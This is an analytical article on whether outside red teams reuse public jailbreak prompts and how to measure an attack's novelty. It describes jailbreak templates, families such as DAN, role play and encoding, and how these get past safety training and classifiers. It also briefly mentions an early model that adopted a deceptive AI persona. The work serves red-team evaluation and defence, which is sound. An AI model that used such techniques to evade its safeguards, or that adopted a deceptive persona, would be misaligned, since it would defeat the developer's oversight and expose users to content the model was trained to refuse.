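# How much outside red teams rely on publicly shared jailbreak prompts

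## Jailbreak prompts and the outside teams that test AI models

A jailbreak prompt is a text written to make an AI model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as one for malware or hate speech. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a text the user types (the prompt). *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that jailbreak prompts have spread on Reddit and Discord since the day ChatGPT came out, and that thousands of users now trade and discuss them there. Developers also pay or invite people from outside the company to attack their models, a practice called red teaming. These testers do the same kind of work as the hobbyists and sometimes use the same prompts, so a developer who pays for a test has reason to ask how much of what the testers submit was already on the internet.

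### Template and payload

A jailbreak prompt that is worth sharing usually has two parts. The payload is the harmful request. The template is everything around it, and it can carry many different payloads. Schematically:

> [A scene in which answering every question is normal.] In this scene somebody asks: [REQUEST]. [An instruction about how the reply should begin.]

The template becomes an attempted jailbreak when its slot contains a request that the model refuses when a user asks it plainly. It makes no difference to a question the model would answer anyway, such as "How do I bake bread?" Anyone who copies the template only has to replace the text in the slot.

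The survey *SoK* (2026) (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security researchers give to surveys) puts this formally. An attacker starts from a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would refuse, and applies a transformation $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt:

$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j).$$

The attack succeeds if $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}})$ returns "true", meaning that the response $R$ does what the original request asked. The judge, which may be a person or another model, compares the response with the original request. It is not shown the transformed prompt $P_j$, because the request may be hard to recognize in that form.

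Filling in a template is the simplest choice of $T$. An attacker can also translate the request into a rare language or write it in a cipher. These transformations change the payload itself, so the prompt has no visible boundary between the jailbreak and the payload.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer or action. Over $N$ attempts it is

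$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(R_i, P_{\text{harm},i}) = \text{true}\big].$$

Language models pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can fail once and work later, and testers often try it several times. More importantly, an attack success rate depends on both the model and the set of attacks used, so different attacks can give a different rate for the same model.

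A technique is the method that an attack uses, whatever its wording. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts techniques into seven families, including impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides the techniques that people devise by hand into two groups, according to why they work. "Competing objectives" attacks set two aims of the model's training against each other. Role play, for example, exploits the training to follow a user's instructions to defeat the training to refuse. "Mismatched generalization" attacks put the request into a form, such as Morse code, that the model understands from its general training but that its safety training did not cover. If this explanation is right, an attack's strength depends partly on what the safety training covered, and a developer who adds Morse code to that training should expect the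 Morse code attack to weaken.

NIST calls an attack universal if it works on a range of separate requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. Both properties make a prompt attractive to post online and to submit as a finding.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this early on, and said in a headline that the two are not the same (Willison, 2024). Respected sources still confuse them. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection as one of the strategies used within jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, defines injection as user prompts altering a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which is broad enough to include every jailbreak.

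A narrower definition of a jailbreak is more useful for counting attacks. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a separate survey devoted to prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's own safety training to get content the model learned to refuse. It defines prompt injection by how it works. The attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model does not reliably separate instructions it should trust from text it should only process. If a visitor talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor, that is an injection, even though it doesn't attack the model's safety training. A role-play prompt typed into a model with no application around it is a jailbreak but not an injection, because it overrides nobody's instructions. An attack can also be both, such as when a text overrides an application's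 instructions to make the model produce forbidden content.

Injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text, and indirect when the attacker hides it in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. In indirect injection, the victim is often the user. Jailbreaks and injections often share techniques. Damianakis and Psounis include personas and bans on refusing in their catalogue because both recur in injections, although they originated in jailbreak research. Somebody looking for the source of a submitted injection may therefore find it in a collection of jailbreaks.

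### What an attack has to get past

Two kinds of safeguard make jailbreaks harder. The first is safety training, which changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer, including refusals. In adversarial training, the developer adds attacks to the training data and trains the model to refuse them.

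The second safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one such design, called Constitutional Classifiers. According to the passages that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, the process begins with a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted categories of content. Anthropic uses these rules to generate synthetic examples and trains the classifiers on them. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as it appears (a token is a word or a piece of one) and can stop the answer before it is finished.

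With both safeguards in place, an attack must get past the classifier, get the model to comply, and produce an answer that the classifier also lets through. The second safeguard adds less protection if the two tend to fail on the same attacks. If each fails on one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when the failures are independent, but one in ten does when they fail on exactly the same attacks. NIST warns that detection systems may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor. Training both on the same examples would be one plausible cause, since an attack unlike any of those examples would be new to both.

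Both learn from examples of attacks, which a developer can write, generate with another model, take from earlier red teaming, or gather from the places where people post them. Public text can also end up in training data without anyone deciding to include it. Willison quotes an example from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) of Claude Opus 4. An early version of that model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because transcripts from the research had ended up in its training data. Anthropic has since decided to put machine-readable marker strings in the transcripts it releases so that developers can filter them out, but people who post jailbreaks on Reddit have no particular reason to do the same.

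### The outsiders and what developers want from them

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for staff who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues. The term has no settled meaning in AI. The paper lists questions to ask about any exercise called red teaming, including who the attackers are, how much time and access they have, and what incentives they work under.

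An outside red team consists of people whom the developer does not employ but who attack its model by invitation. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, mention individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms, and public arenas with bounties or challenges. For the question of where attacks come from, it is more useful to sort outsiders by the terms on which they work:

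- Contractors are experts or firms that a developer engages for a particular campaign, often with access to a model before its release.
- Bounty hunters earn a reward for an attack that meets a published standard.
- Contestants compete in an open event for prizes or a place on a leaderboard.
- Government testers work for public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, and examine risks on which the state has its own expertise or secrets.

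A developer may want new attacks to train on, and bounty hunters and contractors are the obvious people to supply them. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Red teamers found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like forbidden content, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system.

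A developer may also want a held-out test set, which is a collection of attacks kept out of all training so that it can measure a safeguard fairly. Contests suit this well because many people attack the same target under the same rules. Developers can also expand a small set of human prompts. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate a larger set from red teamers' prompts for automated evaluation. If one of the original prompts is copied from a public one, the prompts generated from it will resemble the public prompt too. Once a developer has trained on a submission, it can no longer use that submission as a fair test.

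Third, a developer may want evidence for a safety claim. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make results more trustworthy because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Government testers are the most independent, though outsiders may learn few details of their work. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risk and, according to Anthropic, shares only high-level metrics and guidance. The exact wording of a safety claim can matter a great deal. In June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and said it had heard evidence only of a potential "narrow, non-universal" one. A jailbreak of that kind does not contradict a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak.

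### Copying, reuse and independent invention

The more a red team draws on prompts that a model's safeguards were trained on, the less its test measures resistance to new attacks. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains its safeguards on every public template it can find, then hires a red team that submits 100 attacks. The 90 attacks that come from those templates all fail, but five of the other ten succeed. The overall attack success rate is 5%, while the rate for attacks the safeguards had not seen is 50%.

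A developer can keep a contestant's submission out of the training data, but if the contestant took the prompt from a website, the original may have been in that data for a year, in which case the test set isn't really held out.

Copied jailbreak prompts are useful for checking, after every update, whether a known vulnerability is still fixed. But the developer can run that check itself for little more than the cost of computing, so it hardly needs to pay outsiders for it.

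A submission may resemble something public because the attacker copied a public prompt, changed the payload and perhaps a few words, and handed in the result. An edited template like this is a variant. The attacker may instead have reused a technique, knowing that role play or encoding tends to work and writing a new text on that principle. Damianakis and Psounis stress that an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording and still build the attack in the same way. Such reuse is a useful test of whether a safeguard can detect the method or only the old wordings.

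The third is independent invention, where the attacker invents something that already exists without having seen it. This must be common with techniques, because there are only a few families of them and a curious person will find several in an afternoon. It is much less likely with long texts. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around $10^{250}$ possible 50-token strings. People do not write at random, so two of them may well write the same short command, but a shared paragraph almost certainly has a shared source.

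Someone who independently reinvents a public jailbreak prompt has not relied on the public collections. But if a classifier was trained on the public version, the prompt will resemble its training data whether it was copied or reinvented. Comparing texts can only partly show whether red teams *rely* on public prompts, because that depends on what people read and did. Measures of similarity bear more directly on whether the attacks are *new to the safeguards*, because that depends on the training data, but somebody has to know what the data contained.

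"Public" has to mean that anyone could find the prompt by a stated date, because a prompt that a contestant invents becomes public as soon as the contestant posts it. An attacker who posted a template last year and submits it to a bounty this year hasn't copied anyone, but the developer may still have trained on it.

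## How to tell whether an attack is new

Two attacks can share the same text, the same template, the same technique, or only the same mechanism, meaning the property of the model that the technique exploits. An attack that is new at one level may be old at another, so each level needs its own measure. A hypothetical pair of texts can be used to compare these measures. The first is a 400-word role-play template from a public website, and the second is a contest submission that is identical except for 40 words the contestant replaced.

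### Comparing texts

Hash matching finds exact copies but not near matches. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Identical texts always give the same string, and changing one character in practice gives a completely different one. Comparing these strings is a fast way to check a submission against millions of stored prompts. Hash matching classifies the invented submission as new, and would have done so even if the contestant had only added a space.

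Even a simple check for exact duplicates can remove many records. For *SoK*, their survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets and compared the records byte by byte. Of 868,374 records, 423,876 (48.8%) were exact duplicates. About three quarters of the duplicates came from one family of datasets, TaskTracker, whose 321,888 rows contained only 4,190 distinct instructions.

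Edit distance catches copies that somebody has altered. The distance $d(a,b)$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns text $a$ into text $b$. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The distance between the two invented texts is 40 words, so their similarity is $1 - 40/400 = 0.9$. Few people would call the second text a new template.

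This measure can easily understate how much of an attack was copied, though. If the contestant puts 400 words of unrelated story in front of an unchanged 400-word public template, the distance is 400, the longer text has 800 words, and the similarity drops to 0.5. Moving the template's first 100 words to the end instead has about the same effect, because it takes 100 deletions and 100 insertions. Payloads also distort the result, since two attacks that share a 20-word template but have entirely different 80-word payloads have a similarity of only about 0.2. It is therefore better to remove the payloads first. Damianakis and Psounis replaced them with a placeholder wherever they could separate them from the template.

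Embeddings are meant to catch paraphrases, which may share few words with the original. An encoder, which is itself a language model, turns each text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) counts two attacks on the same request as near-duplicates when their similarity is above 0.95. It also assigns each attack to the closest of seven described attack families, and for that it requires only 0.25. Neither number carries over to a different encoder without a fresh check against pairs that people have judged. The invented pair would probably score close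 to 1 on most encoders.

Prompts with similar meanings don't necessarily use similar techniques. Damianakis and Psounis tested this on 4,663 templates with the payloads removed. They embedded the templates, sorted the vectors into 33 clusters, and compared the clusters with technique labels. Agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, was 0.36 for an ordinary encoder and 0.51 for the same encoder when instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore the topic. But two templates with identical techniques from different datasets shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, against 4.8% for pairs picked at random. The clusters largely reflected each dataset's writing style. A contest submission and a Reddit post also come from different sources, so a low cosine similarity between them is weak evidence that their techniques differ.

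### Labelling techniques and mechanisms

Alternatively, a person or a model can read each attack and name the techniques in it, which requires a list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis published one for prompt injection, called PIAtlas, in October 2026. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They derived the classes by asking what an attacker could change in the text, besides the request itself, to make the model comply. Each answer became a class.

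| Class | What the attacker changes | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | Faking the output of a tool |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Encoding |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority |
| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model judges the request | Giving the model a persona |
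| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal |

The labels apply to stretches of text, so one attack can have several labels. For instance, a persona that the attacker announces in a fake system message counts as both scenario framing and structural spoofing.

Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 templates and quote the words that justified each label. Of these, 4,663 were "curated" templates from thirteen benchmarks (standard test collections), and the rest came from a contest. The median curated template combined two classes and three techniques. About 38% used a single class, and none used more than five.

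To check the labels, the first author labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels. The two sets agreed with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means no labels are missing or superfluous. Both scores are good, but the complete set of techniques was identical for only 56% of the templates, because a single differing label prevents a match. No second person labelled the sample, so the check shows that the model applies the scheme much as one of its designers would, but not whether two independent experts would agree with each other. A claim that a submission uses a particular class is therefore fairly safe, but a claim that it uses a new combination of techniques is less so, because it depends on the whole set of technique labels being right.

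PIAtlas also covers only prompt injection and leaves out dedicated jailbreak sets. Lists made for jailbreaks classify techniques differently. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses thirteen jailbreak techniques and describes them as combinations of 21 "meta-operations", such as replacing or translating words. *Guarding the Guardrails* uses seven families. Because there is no agreed list, a technique can only be new relative to a particular one.

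For the invented pair, the labels depend on which 40 words the contestant replaced. The table compares two possibilities.

| Measure | The new words change names and places | The new words replace a ban on refusing with a claim of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | No match | No match |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cosine similarity | Probably near 1 | Probably near 1 |
| Technique labels | Same | One lost, one gained |
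| Class labels | Same | Social engineering instead of output coercion |

In the second case, the submission is a variant of the public template, but part of it works by a different mechanism. An attack can therefore work in a new way even when its text resembles a public prompt, and a rewritten prompt can still work the same way as the original.

### How the level decides the answer

The number of attacks that count as different depends on the level at which they are compared. Damianakis and Psounis's collection has 4,663 curated templates, all with different texts. These contain 631 different sets of techniques, 41 different sets of classes, and six classes in total.

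Almost no attacks use a new mechanism. Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes, and none required a seventh class of mechanism. Only 779 of those categories bear on the question, because the other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text reaches the model. The rules for admitting a seventh class are strict. Among other requirements, the mechanism has to recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, so a new mechanism doesn't become a class until others have used it too. A client therefore learns very little when a red team reports no new classes.

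New combinations of techniques, on the other hand, are cheap. The number of ways to choose three techniques out of 34 is

$$\binom{34}{3} = \frac{34 \cdot 33 \cdot 32}{3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 5{,}984.$$

Even if all 631 sets in the curated templates had exactly three techniques, nearly 90% of the possible triples would be missing. A contestant who takes a public template, encodes one sentence of it, and adds a false deadline will probably have a combination that no benchmark contains. That combination isn't necessarily a good attack. Most triples may be missing because they are pointless, and some combinations will seem new only because of labelling errors.

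Researchers face the same problem when they count their own attacks. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 28 published jailbreak methods and observed that many studies make only minor changes, such as different parameter settings, within the same general framework. The review excluded those changes from its analysis. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a released attack set whose prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, a string added at the end to make the attack work. Hash matching would count these prompts as hundreds of different attacks. To test whether detectors work on varied requests, the study had to build a new version with 850 distinct requests.

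The technique level is probably the most useful for a developer. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google DeepMind rewards its red teamer for fundamentally different manipulation techniques but not for new wordings, and OpenAI requires its red teamer not to settle into one style of attack. *AutoPI* also argues that evaluations should report how many techniques they covered alongside the attack success rate. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that leaves out the model's weakest point makes the model look more robust than it is.

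### Novelty by effect

A more direct approach is to train a safety classifier only on prompts that were public before some date, then test whether it catches a later attack. An attack it misses is new in the sense that matters to a developer, whatever its wording or label. This approach requires dated attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides time-stamped prompts from a ten-month period, including both jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

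The test needs a baseline, because a poor detector misses old attacks too. Suppose the detector misses 30% of a contest's submissions. If it also misses 30% of the public prompts held out of its training, the submissions are no newer to it than those prompts are. If it misses only 5% of the held-out prompts, the submissions differ from them in some way that matters to the detector. The alarm threshold must stay the same for both sets, because a detector set to flag more prompts will miss fewer attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar evaluation, which fixes one threshold with few false alarms, removes duplicates across datasets, and tests each dataset with a detector that was not trained on it.

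A prompt may look unfamiliar for reasons other than the attack it contains. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. It first used the usual method, in which examples from every dataset appear in both training and testing, and then left one dataset out of training. The usual method gave an AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt) 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. One reason is that each dataset has its own quirks, and a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A detector that has learned such quirks may miss a submission because of its formatting, even when the technique is years old.

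The payload can also make it hard to tell whether an attack is new. A detector may catch a new template because the payload mentions a bomb, or miss an old one because the payload is subtle. Testers can reduce this problem by putting the same payloads into old and new templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a monitoring system for unseen attacks that splits a suspicious prompt into template and payload, then tests whether the template gets harmful answers out of a model. The system therefore doesn't depend on the prompt looking like a known jailbreak.

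Finally, an attack may get through because it is strong rather than new. Experiments by Pu and colleagues roughly separate the two. They trained models to recognise their meta-operations, then tried three attacks that those operations largely cover and four that they treated as unseen. Against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B model, ReNeLLM, a covered attack, succeeded 93.9% of the time, and Flip, an unseen one, 94.4%. After the training, ReNeLLM succeeded 1.0% of the time and Flip 6.3%. Since the two were almost equally strong before the training, unfamiliarity is a plausible reason for the gap, though a comparison of two attacks can't rule out others. The gap also depends on the safeguard. With a different defence, SafeDecoding, the figures were 7.9% and 10.5%, proportionally a much smaller difference. An attack is therefore new relative to a given safeguard, and a result for one developer's classifier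 need not hold for another's.

### Estimating how many attacks are still unseen

The measures above judge one attack at a time. A contest organiser may also want to know how likely the next submission is to belong to a family nobody has submitted yet. If that chance is tiny, there is little point in keeping the contest open.

Biologists have the same problem with species, and a standard answer comes from code breaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If $n$ is the number of submissions and $\Phi_1$ is the number of families that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next submission belongs to an unseen family is

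$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

If 12 families appear exactly once among 1,000 submissions, the estimate is 1.2%.

It may seem odd that families seen once can reveal anything about families seen never. Suppose each submission comes from family $i$ with a fixed probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Family $i$ then appears exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all families and dividing by $n$ gives

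$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Phi_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is also the probability that the last of the $n$ submissions belongs to a family that does not appear among the other $n-1$. The estimate removes each submission in turn and counts how often its family disappears with it. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large samples in this setting, where a zoologist repeatedly observes animals and each species has a fixed probability of being seen.

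Contestants are not like the zoologist's animals, because they read each other's work. A simple model shows what copying does. Let each submission start a new family with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise copy an earlier submission picked at random. A new family adds one to $\Phi_1$. A copy takes one away if the copied submission was the only member of its family, which happens with probability $\Phi_1/n$. The share $s = \Phi_1/n$ therefore settles where

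$$s = \alpha - (1-\alpha)s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

For small $\alpha$, this is about half the true chance. In such a contest, 12 single families in 1,000 submissions would mean the true chance is about 2.4%, twice the estimate. The error can be much larger if somebody copies every new attack as soon as it appears, because then no family stays single and the estimate is zero, however inventive the contestants are.

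Adapting an attack can push the estimate in the opposite direction. When contestants rewrite a template and the organiser groups submissions by wording, each rewrite may count as a separate family. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it applied the estimate to texts grouped by overlapping words. Paraphrases were grouped separately, which inflated the number of singles, so the paper treats its results as upper bounds on novelty. Contestants also change tactics when a defence changes, so the probabilities don't stay fixed.

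If contestants take their attacks from public websites, a family that is new to the contest may already have been on Reddit for three years. The estimate then measures, at best, how much of the public material nobody has submitted yet.

Published work on red teaming language models does not seem to use Good–Turing estimates. The nearest use is in fuzzing, the testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if a fuzzing campaign has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. Such a bound would appeal to a developer whose red team has found nothing, but a fuzzer generates its inputs by a known random process, unlike people trying to win prize money. *Blind-Spot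 Mass* (2026) applies the idea to the related question of whether a machine-learning system has enough data for the situations it will meet in use, and there too a key step is deciding what counts as a species.

Red-teaming papers tend to report how evenly the attacks are spread over categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system for prompt injection, uses Shannon entropy for this. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category $k$ and there are $K$ categories, the normalised entropy is

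$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The score is 0 when all the attacks fall into one category and 1 when they are spread evenly. *ASPIRE* calculates it separately for the consequences of the attacks, the injection methods and the places where the injected text was hidden, and corrects for small samples. This is a good way to notice a red team that keeps repeating itself, but it doesn't measure novelty, because a red team that copied equal numbers of old prompts from every category would score 1.

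### Dates and evidence of copying

An attack can only be new compared with something. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this explicit with a novelty score that measures an attack's distance from the prompts the system started with, the patterns in public benchmarks and the known attack families. In general, if $C_t$ is the set of prompts that were public at time $t$, the novelty of an attack $x$ is

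$$N(x, C_t) = 1 - \max_{y \in C_t} \text{sim}(x,y).$$

Adding prompts to the comparison set $C_t$ can only lower this number or leave it unchanged. A small set therefore makes a red team look more original, and a novelty score is nearly meaningless without a description of the set.

A prompt's date matters as much as its contents. If a contestant submits a template in March and posts it on Reddit in April, the contestant will seem to have copied it when it is compared with a collection from May. The collector's date may also be much later than the original post, particularly when people repost old prompts. Damianakis and Psounis note that the largest collections remain private, such as the raw logs of over 40 million submissions to Gandalf, an online game about tricking a model into revealing a password. A prompt may therefore match nothing in the public collections even if it has circulated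 among thousands of players.

Even an exact match with an older public prompt doesn't prove that the submitter copied it. Of the 4,663 curated templates, 542 appear in both the TaskTracker datasets and another dataset called SEP. The texts alone don't show whether one took them from the other or both took them from a third source. One outside clue is that Sahar Abdelnabi is an author of both. For a contest submission, a match may likewise mean that the contestant wrote the public version under another name, or that both versions come from an older post that has since disappeared.

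Better evidence of copying comes from details that two people are unlikely to produce independently, such as a shared spelling mistake or a leftover placeholder from the public version. Drafts, time stamps and the contestants' own accounts of where they got their ideas are better still. Low similarity doesn't show that a contestant worked alone either, because anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a public template until neither a hash nor the edit distance connects it to the source.

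## What the public collections of jailbreak prompts contain and how they spread

Comparing a submission with public prompts requires a collection that records each prompt's source and posting date. Shen and colleagues built the best-known one from posts between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. It contains 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts. The collection is now a historical record. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site where uploaders must name the model they are writing for, about 90% of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5.

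### How Shen and colleagues found the prompts

The team gathered 168,687 posts from three Reddit forums about ChatGPT. In two of them, it kept only posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks or as ways around the rules. It treated every post in the third, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, as a candidate. The team also searched a public directory for Discord servers about ChatGPT, which are groups that people need an invitation link to join. It inspected the 20 servers with the most members and found six with channels for sharing prompts. It took further prompts from three websites and two existing datasets.

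| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 | 30% |
| Discord | 6 servers | 469 | 33% |
| Websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | 509 | 36% |
| Existing datasets | 2 datasets | 2 | 0.1% |

For most of these prompts, the team relied on users' tags and titles to decide what counted as a jailbreak. To check the labels, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the ordinary ones. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). That figure measures their agreement with each other, not with the users.

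*JailbreaksOverTime* reports a stricter check of the same data, looking for templates that work with any payload. It started with 3,219 records labelled as jailbreaks, of which 2,674 remained after duplicates were removed. A keyword filter then removed 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT. These were mostly long role-play stories written to get explicit content out of a poorly protected model, and users couldn't swap in a different request. More filtering and labelling by hand left 866 reusable templates and 72 that already contained a payload, together 35% of the 2,674. The rest included harmful requests with no jailbreak around them, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt.

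The starting figure of 3,219 is larger than Shen and colleagues' 1,405, so the selections differ and the 35% can't be applied directly from one to the other. But a lot of the text tagged "jailbreak" on a website would clearly be useless to a red-teamer with a different payload.

JailbreakChat was closer to a catalogue of templates. Users uploaded prompts to the website, which added them after a brief check, and other users voted them up or down based on whether they worked. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from it. *JailbreaksOverTime* recovered the voting history from 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 single-message templates with a marked slot for the payload. The favourite on June 9, 2023 told ChatGPT to simulate a "developer mode" in which the usual rules did not apply.

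The votes are an imperfect measure of how well a prompt worked. The site listed the most popular prompts first, so new visitors were most likely to try those and vote for them.

*JailbreaksOverTime* built most of its benchmark from those 76 templates. To imitate real use, it drew ten prompts for each day of its ten-month period and gave each draw its own payload. On average, half of the draws favoured templates with many votes, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest. This produced 3,000 of the benchmark's 3,900 jailbreak prompts, so each template appears about 39 times on average.

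### Sorting the prompts into groups

To find how many of their 1,405 prompts were versions of each other, Shen and colleagues calculated the edit-distance similarity of every pair and linked two prompts if it was above 0.5. Only 0.457% of the pairs, about 4,500, were linked, so each prompt was linked to about six others on average.

They then looked for groups of prompts with many links inside the group and few to the outside. The usual score for such a grouping is its modularity:

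$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{w_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total weight of the links (a link's weight is the similarity of the two prompts it joins), $w_c$ is the weight of the links inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the link weights of all the prompts in the group. The first term is the share of link weight that falls inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the links were random. The Louvain algorithm starts with every prompt in its own group and moves a prompt into a neighbour's group whenever this raises $Q$. When no move raises $Q$, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.

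The result was 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found 127, 130 and 140 groups, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The threshold of 0.5 probably matters more, because a lower one would add links and tend to merge groups. Shen and colleagues chose it after looking at how the similarities were distributed.

About 91% of the groups contain fewer than nine prompts. Shen and colleagues examined 11 larger groups in detail. In four of them, the most distinctive words include "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", the name of a character who ignores OpenAI's rules. The same idea has spread through prompts whose wording differs too much for an edit-distance measure to connect them, so grouping by text can separate prompts that share a technique.

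### The main families of template

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, sorted a smaller collection of 448 prompts by technique. The prompts came from FlowGPT, JailbreakChat, Reddit, Discord and the code-sharing site GitHub. Shen and colleagues also searched most of these sites, so the two collections must overlap and their sizes can't be added together. Yu and colleagues skipped prompts with negative votes and removed duplicates, but deliberately kept the many edited versions of well-known templates such as DAN.

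Three researchers read the prompts separately, proposed categories, and revised them in discussion until they agreed. Two people then classified the prompts using the final list. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.873. The list has five categories, and the first four contain ten patterns in total.

| Category | What the template does | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
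| Disguised intent | Gives a harmless reason for the request | Research or testing; a joke |
| Role play | Changes who is speaking or where | A character; an imagined situation |
| Structured response | Dictates the form of the answer | Another language; continuing a given text; program code |
| Virtual AI simulation | Has the model imitate a different AI | One with more privileges; one that behaves in the opposite way; an invented one |
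| Hybrid strategies | Combines several of the above | None of its own |

Many of Shen and colleagues' groups fit fairly easily into this table. Their "Basic" group contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants, which give the model a character and repeatedly say it has no rules. The "Advanced" group is a hybrid that adds a claim of developer privileges, a false story about why the model has never heard of them, and an order to make up an answer if the model doesn't know one. Prompts in the "Opposite" group set up two characters, the second of whom contradicts the first. Prompts in the "Virtualization" group hide their instructions inside a fictional world.

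Because the 448 prompts follow only ten patterns, a red-teamer who has read a few dozen public templates has probably met most of the ideas in them, even without having read thousands of the wordings. A copied wording is fairly easy to recognise because public templates are long. The average jailbreak prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection has 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as an ordinary prompt, and the "Advanced" group averages 934. The average length rose during 2023 and peaked in the months when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past the new safeguards, although longer prompts were not significantly more successful in tests on GPT-3.5.

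Jailbreaks are harder to recognise by their meaning. When Shen and colleagues embedded all their prompts, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. A red-teamer's role-play attack could therefore be close to a public jailbreak in an embedding just because both are role play.

### Who writes and posts them

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts in Shen and colleagues' data, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt. About 79% of those 803 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking was mainly a hobby for amateurs.

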